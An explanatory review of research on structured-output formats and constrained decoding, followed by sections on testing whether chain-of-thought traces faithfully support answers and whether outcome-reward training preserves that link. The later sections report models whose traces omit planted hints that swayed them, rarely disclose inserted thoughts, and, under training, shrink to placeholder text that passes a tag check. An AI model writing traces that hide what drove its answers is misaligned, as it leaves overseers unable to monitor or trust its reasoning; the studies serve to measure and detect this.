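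Some of these results seem particular to Qwen models. The evidence of memorised benchmarks comes from Qwen, and Qwen base models account for nearly all the gain behind Lyu's 82%. Alam and Rastogi tested the format bonus only on Qwen, so their work doesn't show whether it generalises. But Chang and colleagues found the gap between strict and lenient gains in SmolLM2 and OLMo-2 as well as Qwen. The size of the gap depends on what the model already does. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use a box instead of hash marks, the strict gain fell from 69.1 points to 6.9, presumably because the model already knew how to use boxes. For SmolLM2, which was poor at both formats, the two gains were almost equal.

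### When a trained format overrides the request

Learning one format can make a model worse at following a request for another. Chang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box their answers, then asked them to put the answer after hash marks instead. The original model followed this request 95.5% of the time. The rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. When the four models that got worse left out the hash marks, they almost always used a box. The same four also got worse under two other wordings of the request.

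The effect ran in only one direction. Models trained on hash marks still used a box at least 99.5% of the time when asked to. Qwen's earlier familiarity with boxes may explain the difference. Another model, OLMo-2, already followed requests for JSON and for XML (a tag-based format) more than 97% of the time, and training on one hardly affected its use of the other.

Chang and colleagues also showed that examples can create such a habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two sets of 7,377 responses that were identical except for the marker before the final answer. Before fine-tuning, strict accuracy was 56 points higher with boxes than with hash marks. Training on hash marks reversed the gap, making strict accuracy 54 points higher with hash marks, while training on boxes left the gap almost unchanged. Both sets lowered lenient accuracy from about 70% to 55%, so the model got worse at the problems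 while learning the marker.

A lenient scorer could recover the answer from most of the GSM8K responses, and the accuracy of those answers hardly depended on which format the model was trained on and which was requested. On MATH-500, some responses used the right marker but put the wrong value after it. In 67 of 500 responses, one model trained on hash marks gave a correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks. In one case, it worked out −50 and then reported 50. A strict scorer would mark this response wrong, although the reasoning had reached the right answer.

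### How constrained decoding works

Developers who need a guaranteed format can enforce it while the model writes. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe constrained decoding as a loop:

1. A program checks the text written so far against the required grammar or schema.
2. It works out which tokens could legally come next and builds a mask that blocks the rest.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token, as usual.
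4. The program sets the blocked tokens' probabilities to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
5. It samples one token, adds it to the text and starts again, until the output is complete.

For an allowed token, the new probability is

p′(token) = p(token) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens. The division by Z is called renormalising. If the model gave allowed tokens 80% of the probability, each of them becomes 1.25 times as likely.

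Scaling keeps the proportions between allowed tokens at one step, but it can change the proportions between complete outputs. Suppose the model is filling in the answer field for the library shelf, the schema allows only a whole number followed by a closing brace, and each number is one token. The model starts with 27 in 60% of cases, usually because it is about to write out the last addition, and with 34 in the other 40%.

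| Text in the answer field | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `27 + 7}` | 54% | 0% |
| `27}` | 6% | 60% |
| `34}` | 36% | 40% |
| `34 books}` | 4% | 0% |

Without the mask, a valid output is six times as likely to contain 34 as 27, but the mask makes 27 more likely. It allows 27 as a first token because 27 is a whole number, then blocks the plus sign that would have led to the right result. By then, the program can't go back and choose 34.

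Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that other methods try to preserve the model's relative probabilities for complete valid outputs. Doing this exactly is impractical, so these methods approximate it, for example by sampling repeatedly.

The invented example also shows that the measured effect of constrained decoding depends on the scorer. A strict scorer gives the unconstrained model 36%, because it rejects "27 + 7" and "34 books". Constrained decoding raises this score to 40%. But a lenient scorer that accepts both responses would give the unconstrained model 94%. Constrained decoding therefore improves the strict score slightly while removing most of the answers a person would have accepted.

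Enforcing a format can also change how fast a model writes, but it does not always cause the slowdown that Hu and Wu measured. When Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a set of function-call schemas, it took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with a framework called Outlines and 6 with one called Guidance. Guidance saves time by filling in text that the schema fully determines, such as a field name.

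### Why the answer field should come last

A language model writes from left to right, so the order of fields determines what it can use when it chooses an answer. Consider this object:

```
{"answer": 34, "reasoning": "45 - 18 = 27, and 27 + 7 = 34."}
```

The model has to give 34 as its answer before it writes any of the calculation. Wei and colleagues' test of reasoning after the answer suggests that this order loses nearly all the benefit of writing steps. The order is easy to create by accident, since a program that sorts field names alphabetically will put "answer" before "reasoning". A model that can think privately before it writes the object is less affected.

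*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) provides related evidence from four small models. The models got 26.8% of problems right when the JSON schema had only an answer field, and 36.5% when it also had a field for a short rationale. Each model was tested on only 20 examples per task type. The study compared having a rationale with having none, so it doesn't separately measure the effect of the order of rationale and answer.

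In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy on logic puzzles rose by about 8 points when the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it. In free text, the model often started filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and early mistakes spread to later entries. The JSON format improved the order of its work by giving it a separate field for reasoning.

### Does the prompt or the decoder lower accuracy?

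*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the possibility that structured output reduces accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's main result as lower accuracy when models reasoned inside a JSON schema instead of in free text. The affected tasks included GSM8K and a puzzle asking for the last letter of each word in a list. Many later papers attributed the drop to constrained decoding. The company dottxt replied in 2024 that the constrained and unconstrained tests had not been comparable.

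In 2025, Geng and colleagues reported the opposite result. They compared several constrained decoding frameworks on about 10,000 real JSON schemas and on separate reasoning tasks. They found that constrained decoding improved task performance by up to 4%, even on GSM8K. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and its framework performed best overall, so an independent test would be useful.

These results could both be right. Comparing JSON with free text changes the prompt as well as the decoder, because the prompt has to specify JSON. To isolate the decoder's effect, researchers have to keep the prompt the same and turn the mask on or off. Lee and colleagues did this with six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The table gives each model's average accuracy in free text, followed by the change in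 percentage points when the prompt specified a format and when the decoder also enforced it.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

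For most of these models, asking for the format reduced accuracy more than enforcing it did. When the prompt included both a grammar and examples, accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 points from the request and another 1.6 from constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant loss in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the loss was present even without constrained decoding.

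The scoring was lenient. If a response did not parse, the scoring program still searched the text for an answer, and a language model judged the mathematics answers. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%. Enforcement would have been much more useful for software that had to discard every invalid object.

Response length may help explain the prompt's effect. Lee and colleagues found that about 71% of structured responses were shorter than the same model's free-text response to the same question. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the structured response was much shorter or much longer. This happened with and without the mask, so the prompt's request for structure seems to have changed how much reasoning the models wrote.

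Ray tested smaller models, and the decoder appeared to reduce their accuracy more. Two Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, attempted simple problems in arithmetic, logic and text manipulation. One version of the test only requested JSON in the prompt, while the other enforced a schema with only an answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid objects from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Accuracy fell 20 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B but rose for SmolLM2, which had done badly without enforcement. Qwen2.5-3B, tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

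The arithmetic problems look much like the "27 + 7" example. Without the mask, the three smaller models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time (lenient accuracy), but an answer that was both right and usable by software only 3.3% of the time (strict accuracy). With the mask, both figures were 5.3%, so lenient accuracy fell by 27 points and strict accuracy rose by 2. But the enforced schema also left no room for reasoning, so the drop in lenient accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the mask alone.

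Ray's most striking result came from a task that needed hardly any reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry, copying details such as the date and length. Every object was valid whether the prompt only requested JSON or the decoder enforced the schema, but the share with correct details was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

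Masking alone does not easily explain this result. If 91.5% of the unconstrained objects were valid and correct, a mask that allowed those objects should not have made them less likely. The two tests may have differed in some other way, or the decoder may have enforced something narrower than the schema, such as a particular field order or spacing. Ray did not isolate the cause, but did find that SmolLM2's accuracy with an enforced schema changed when a different program ran the model. The calendar result is a good reason to test a whole system before using it, but it is weaker evidence about constrained decoding in general.

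Nguyen and colleagues turned the argument about masking into a proof. Fix the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format, and count an unreadable answer as wrong. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer in the right form. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the next allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, so

accuracy with the mask = P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

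where the Z values are those totals along the way to the correct answer. Each Z is at most 1, so the accuracy can't be lower than P. In the library shelf example, the correct path has Z values of 1 and 0.9, which gives 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40. The proof doesn't cover lenient scoring, where the same mask took accuracy from 94% to 40%. It also fails if the grammar excludes the correct answer, and it says nothing definite about a mask that restricts the reasoning, since such a mask can remove good reasoning as well as bad.

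Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding did better when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. On the last-letter puzzle, they let six Qwen models reason in free text, then had a separate model, Qwen3-32B, extract the answer into JSON. Constraining the extraction raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The constraints enforced JSON and also required the answer to contain exactly four letters, because each puzzle had four names. Ruling out impossible answers this way produced larger and more consistent gains than enforcing the format, up to 17.4% across their last-letter tests.

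Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee's team that reasoning in JSON often does worse than reasoning in free text, mainly because of the prompt. They view the decoder more favourably, partly because they count unreadable answers as wrong and add information about which answers are possible. Their last-letter comparison also applied the mask only after the reasoning was complete, when a larger model had little to do but copy the answer.

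### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish its reasoning before requiring a strict format. In the simplest version, the model writes a free-text solution, then converts it to JSON in a second call. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open models, this raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, by an average of 6.8 points, and lowered it significantly in only 2. It uses about twice as many tokens.

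Models with a separate thinking stage can do something similar in one request by reasoning in a private scratchpad before writing the structured output. Lee and colleagues found that this raised accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but lowered it in 11. The amount of thinking depended mainly on the question and hardly changed with the requested format, so the models did not seem to shorten their reasoning to save room for JSON.

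A third option is to let the model write freely in its visible response and constrain only the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues switch on the mask when the model produces a chosen trigger token, such as the one that would normally end its response. This added fewer than 15 tokens per response in their tests. Ray also got the best results by adding the structure late. In the small test that compared answer-only and rationale schemas, models that reasoned first and formatted the answer afterward reached 40.7% accuracy, and every object was valid.

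The remedy works less well when the structured text is the final output. Lee and colleagues asked models to write essays and other long texts in LaTeX, and a judge scored the quality. Qwen3-8B lost 13.7 points when it wrote in LaTeX directly and 6.1 when it wrote in plain text first and converted the result. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging did not restore the lost points, so the writing had become worse. Having the model think before writing did not solve the problem either.

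Some recent closed models don't seem to lose accuracy on reasoning tasks when asked for a specific format. When Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, compared with free text. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5-nano. Four models from three companies are too few to show that closed models in general now avoid this loss, and their developers have not published enough about their training to explain the difference.

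GPT-5.4-nano also had a severe problem with enforced formats other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 59 points, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly on JSON and the skill did not carry over to other formats.

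## How can one test whether the intermediate steps support the answer?

Researchers test whether a model used the steps it wrote by changing the trace or the prompt, or by having another model assess the trace. A trace can pass any one of these tests and still not support the answer.

### Changing the trace

The simplest test is to cut the trace short and ask for the answer early. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after every sentence and counted how often the model still gave its original answer. Their score is 0 if no cut changes the answer, and higher when cuts often change it, even late in the trace. The score was 0.44 on AQuA (algebra problems) and 0.02 on ARC-Easy (school science questions).

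Difficulty may explain much of this gap. Without writing any steps, the model got 96% of ARC-Easy questions right but only 28% of AQuA problems. Size mattered too, since on seven of the eight tasks a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the largest model did. An unchanged answer may therefore mean only that the model could solve the problem without the trace. The trace could still be accurate, because a model might solve the library shelf problem before it writes anything, then write down the same subtraction and addition it had used.

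A changed answer isn't conclusive either. If a tester cuts the shelf trace after "45 - 18 = 27", the model may answer 27 because that is the last number in the text. The change shows that the trace affects the answer, but the full trace may still omit other influences, such as an answer key in the prompt.

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model introduce a mistake into one sentence of the trace, after which the first model continued from that sentence and answered again. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. By the same score, mistakes affected the answer more than cuts did on all eight tasks. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored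 the mistake or corrected it.

Structured steps allow a more exact version of this test. In the list of shelf values, a tester can change `after_borrowing` from 27 to 28. If the model uses this line, its answer should change from 34 to 35. A change to 35 is stronger evidence that the model uses the line than a change to any other number. The form of the trace can also affect how much the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with methods that split a question into smaller ones. Inserted mistakes changed the final answer most often when the model answered each smaller question separately, and least often with ordinary reasoning.

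Paraphrasing a trace tests whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. But accuracy would also stay the same if the answer didn't depend on the trace at all.

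### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the trace. They included worked examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, while its traces gave other reasons. Many later tests plant a direct hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", after checking that the model does not choose B without it. If the model now switches to B, the tester looks for the hint in the trace. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the usual score as a fraction:

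hint score = switches to the hinted answer where the trace credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 50 answers and 20 of the traces cite it as a reason, the score is 40%. Questions where the hint doesn't change the answer don't count. A high score shows that traces usually cite this one planted influence, but their other steps could still be wrong or irrelevant.

The same paper proves that a system can get a perfect score by removing hints. A second model checks whether the first model's explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the system removes the hint and the first model goes back to its original answer, so the case no longer counts as a switch. The proof assumes that the second model makes no errors and that the first always gives the same response to the same prompt. Such a system stops uncredited hints from affecting the final answer, but the first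 model is just as likely as before to leave a hint out of its explanation.

The score also depends on what counts as crediting a hint. Suppose a trace notes that the professor suggested B, then says that careful analysis also led to B. A keyword search would count the hint as credited because the trace mentions the professor, but a judge that checks whether the trace gives the hint as a reason for the answer would not. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that the overall score varied by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on the method. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, the gap reached 43.4 points. The judge's stricter standard seems closer to causal faithfulness, because a model that chose another answer without the hint probably didn't reach B independently.

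### Is a trace that omits the hint false or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse omission with inaccuracy. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it will leave things out even when what it includes is accurate. They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the switches to the hinted answer, the trace did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these traces.

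Replacing such a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. So at least some of the traces affected the answer. Another test used many sampled responses to each prompt to estimate the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B after 16 attempts, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With hints in metadata or in marks beside the answer, it hardly rose with more attempts.

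Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that could never report the hint would not improve with more attempts. They argue that random variation would have produced similar growth for every hint. But random variation could also produce different growth if the model mentions the hints at different rates to begin with. If a model mentions one hint in 20% of its responses and another in 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 97% for the first and under 2% for the second.

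Their best evidence comes from separating the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, trace written with the hint) − p(original prompt, original trace)

Suppose p is 10% with the original prompt and trace, 25% if only the hint is added to the prompt, and 60% if only the other trace is swapped in. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50. In the actual tests with the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in metadata.

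These traces therefore influenced the model's answer rather than just justifying a choice it had already made. But a reader couldn't have learned from them that the professor's suggestion mattered. A model might write a one-sided argument for B because of the hint, then choose B because of the argument, without mentioning the hint in the trace.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gives this omission more weight, treating Turpin's result as evidence of a structural gap between the reasoning that models report and the factors that drive their answers. It also cites work showing that traces can pass as faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. For someone using traces to look for hidden influences, an incomplete trace can be as unhelpful as a false one. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention is not enough to prove a trace unfaithful. They do not claim that all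 traces are faithful.

Response length also gives their view some support. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared each model's responses that mentioned a planted cue with those that didn't. The response that didn't mention the cue was shorter in 69% of comparisons for a Gemini reasoning model, 73% for DeepSeek's and 82% for Qwen's. All three mentioned cues more often than non-reasoning models did, although the rate varied widely by cue.

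A model's own account of its trace doesn't reliably show whether the steps support the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' traces. The insertions changed the answers, but the models rarely acknowledged them. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1%. When it was plausible, the rates were 14.2% and 35.3%.

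### Asking a judge

To check whether the trace agrees with the answer, a judge can read the trace without the final answer and state what it concludes, and a program can compare that conclusion with the answer. A match establishes agreement but not causal faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning produced the answer, since the model could have copied the answer from an answer key.

Judges are less reliable when they have to assess the steps. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and replaced one step in each with a plausible version that did not follow from the steps before it. This measures whether the steps are logically consistent, not whether the model used them, although the paper calls it a test of causality. In one task, the judge received the steps up to the altered one and had to assess that step. In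 the other, it received the whole trace and had to find the error.

| Judge | Rejected an altered step | Rejected a sound step | Found the exact step in a full trace | Reported an error in a sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms matter most when errors are rare. Given full traces, o4-mini reported an error in 94.2% of the altered ones and 40.4% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one trace in ten contained an error, only about a fifth of the traces it flagged would actually have one.

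The judges also failed to notice missing reasoning. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the three judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, so it is not an independent human standard. The study also used one fixed prompt per task, and newer models have since overtaken its judges, so current judges may do better.

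*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on unaltered traces. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, looking for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions or an explanation built around an answer chosen in advance. They flagged 185 of the 790 traces that led to correct answers. Shen and colleagues then compared 11 ways of finding the flagged traces, including option shuffling, which reorders the choices in a multiple-choice question. The table gives F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a method flags exactly the same traces as the experts.

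| Task and model that wrote the traces | Random guess | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| Algebra, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 30.3 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| Biology, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 63.2 | 44.4 | 42.5 |

Judges usually did best, but their scores fell to about 40 to 55 on Gemini's traces. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more plausible explanations, which makes the flaws harder to see. On Gemini's biology answers, cutting the trace short worked better than the judge.

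The comparison probably favours judges. The experts could not observe the models' internal computation, so they based their labels on the text, which is also what a judge reads. A method that correctly detected that a model had not used a well-written trace would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

### Predicting behaviour from the trace

A second model can also use the trace to predict how the first will answer when the question changes. Suppose the shelf trace shows the correct subtraction and addition, and the tester changes the number of borrowed books from 18 to 20. The second model, relying on the trace, would predict 32. If the first model still answers 34 because it is copying an old answer key, the wrong prediction shows that its answer didn't come from the steps in the trace.

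A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because the second model may have solved the new question itself. Testers can check for this by asking the second model to predict with and without the trace. Zaman and Srivastava point out that even a useful trace may be incomplete. It can contain enough for an observer to reproduce the answer without mentioning a hint that influenced that answer.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

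*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets out three conditions that do not depend on a particular hint or task. Ideally, information from the prompt (P) reaches the answer (A) only through the trace, or chain of thought (C).

- **Sufficiency** means that H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the trace alone should leave little doubt about the answer.
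- **Completeness** means that I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, which here measures how much the prompt adds to what the trace already reveals about the answer.
- **Necessity** means that the answer depends causally on the trace, so that changing the trace can change the answer.

A response can meet some of these conditions and fail others:

| Response | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
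|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies 34 from an answer key and writes correct steps that end in 34. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The trace stops at "45 - 18 = 27". The model adds the 7 from the prompt and answers 34. | No | No | Yes |
| The prompt asks for heads or tails. The trace reads "I'll pick one", and the model picks at random. | No | Yes | No |

In the second case, changing 27 to 28 would change the answer to 35, so the model does use the trace. But the trace leaves out the returned books, which the model accounted for straight from the prompt. This is harmless, so an incomplete trace is not always a sign of deception.

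The first case shows a limit of the formula for completeness. For any one set of probabilities,

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Completeness follows from sufficiency because entropy can't be negative here. If the trace already determines the answer, the prompt can't add any information about it. Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, but these two are independent only if they are measured with different models or probabilities. The formula can detect a hint that leads to an answer the trace doesn't account for, but only the necessity condition can detect a trace that justifies a copied answer and then states it.

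### Measuring the conditions with masks and gradients

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate reference model and calculating its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two conditions, they first use masks on attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. One mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, and another stops them from attending to the trace. They compare the resulting answer probabilities with the normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

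- KL-DE measures the change when the answer can't attend to the prompt. A low value should indicate completeness.
- KL-Nec measures the change when the answer can't attend to the trace. A high value should indicate necessity.

The first mask does not fully isolate the written trace, because the trace tokens can still attend to the prompt. Their internal representations may carry a hint from the prompt to the answer even if the hint does not appear in the trace's text.

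KL divergence is also unstable when a model is almost certain of its answer. Suppose the model normally answers 34 with near certainty. The divergence is about 4.6 if masking lowers the probability of 34 to 1%, and about 9.2 if masking lowers it to 0.01%. The second score is twice as large, although the masked model almost never answers 34 in either case. Jia and colleagues found this instability in KL-DE on a model they had trained to repair code.

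They therefore prefer measures based on gradients. For each token, they calculate how strongly a tiny change in its numerical representation would affect the loss on the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer tokens, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec should mean that the answer relies more on the trace. However, the two measures aren't independent, since one share tends to fall as the other rises. A longer trace can also raise Grad-Nec simply by adding more tokens to the sum. Because gradients describe only very small changes, they can't show what would happen if someone replaced a whole step.

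To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues planted hints in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic assessed whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. The entropy measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

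The hints may explain the reversal. Suppose the model openly writes in its trace that the professor suggested B and that it will follow the suggestion. Blocking the trace may have little effect on the answer, because the model can still follow the hint in the prompt. KL-Nec would then give an honest trace a low score simply because it repeated something in the prompt. A version that uses a reference model has a similar weakness, since that model may solve the question without the trace even if the original model needed it.

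The validation supports the gradient measures only weakly. Jia and colleagues compared just two models, so a measure unrelated to the traces would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly. The reference ranking came from judges applying a hint test, which measures whether a trace mentions an influence, not whether the model used the rest of the trace.

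## Does rewarding only the answer keep the trace connected to it?

An outcome reward keeps the trace connected to the answer only when the model needs the trace to get the answer right. Suppose a model can solve the library shelf problem before it writes anything. In one rollout it writes out the subtraction and the addition, and in another it writes only "I'll work out how many books are left". Both rollouts end in 34, so they get the same reward and the same advantage. But if the model usually fails when it skips the steps, rollouts with steps get higher rewards on average and training makes them more common.

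In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how often training with an outcome reward strengthens or weakens the connection between the trace and the answer. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and used two measures to compare traces from before and after training.

### Measuring importance and sufficiency

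The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of the test that cuts a trace short and asks for the answer early. Yu and colleagues cut the trace after each token and make the model answer at once. They record the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then compare it with the probability after the full trace:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For two yes-or-no events it is

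JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy of an event with the given probability. JS is 0 if the probabilities are equal and can't exceed 1 bit. The table applies the formula to two invented traces for the shelf problem, with four cuts instead of one per token. Each entry is the probability of answering 34.

| Trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Full trace | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
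| Model already knows the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Model needs the steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 bits |

In the second row, the four divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.40 and 0, which average about 0.36. Yu and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm. With natural logarithms, the same trace would score 0.25, so their CIR scores are safer to compare with each other than with this example.

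CIR also depends on when the model reaches its answer. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the score would be only 0.13 bits, even though the model needed the trace. A model that solves the problem early and spends the rest of the trace checking can therefore score much like one that never needed a trace.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), checks whether another model can get an answer from the trace without seeing the question. A program first deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. A verifier, gpt-4o-mini, then derives an answer from the remaining text, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the remaining text is "45 - 18 = 27, and 27 + 7 =", the verifier should get 34 both times. If it is "Subtract the borrowed books and add the returned ones", the verifier needs the question to get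 34, so SR is 0.

Yu and colleagues point out that SR is lenient because the verifier may fill in missing steps. SR also doesn't require the steps to be correct, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Changes in SR were almost the same with gpt-4.1-mini as the verifier.

### What happened on 40 tasks

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks in which a program scores each answer from 0 to 1. They included rotating a matrix, solving equations and filling in a four-by-four sudoku. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could already sometimes solve. They trained the model separately on each task with GRPO, using 20,000 examples and allowing up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

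CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Traces that started out vague or unimportant usually stayed that way. The correlation between a task's scores before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

On a task that involved several changes to a matrix, the model's accuracy improved while its trace shrank to a general plan that listed few or none of the intermediate matrices. Llama-3.2-3B, one of three other models in the study, lost even more of its trace on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its trace was just the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here", which would pass a tag check.

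To test whether the traces affected performance, Yu and colleagues trained the model again with the same settings but made it answer immediately. Compared with this control, training with a trace lowered the average final score by 0.053 on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, and raised it by 0.18 on tasks where at least one had ended higher. The control is more convincing than the low CIR scores alone because it doesn't depend on when the model reached its answer or how it reacts to a trace cut off mid-sentence.

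Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. Across all 40 tasks, larger gains in accuracy were associated with larger gains in SR but had no clear relationship with changes in CIR.

The results varied with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B ended with a higher SR on more tasks, but its CIR stayed near zero on some. Yu and colleagues also tried the Dr. GRPO variant on five tasks and got very similar traces. For advanced geometry, one of the paper's prominent examples, they write in the main text that Qwen2.5-3B's traces improved on both measures, but they report in an appendix that both measures fell.

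The same training had a different effect on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems required better intermediate reasoning.

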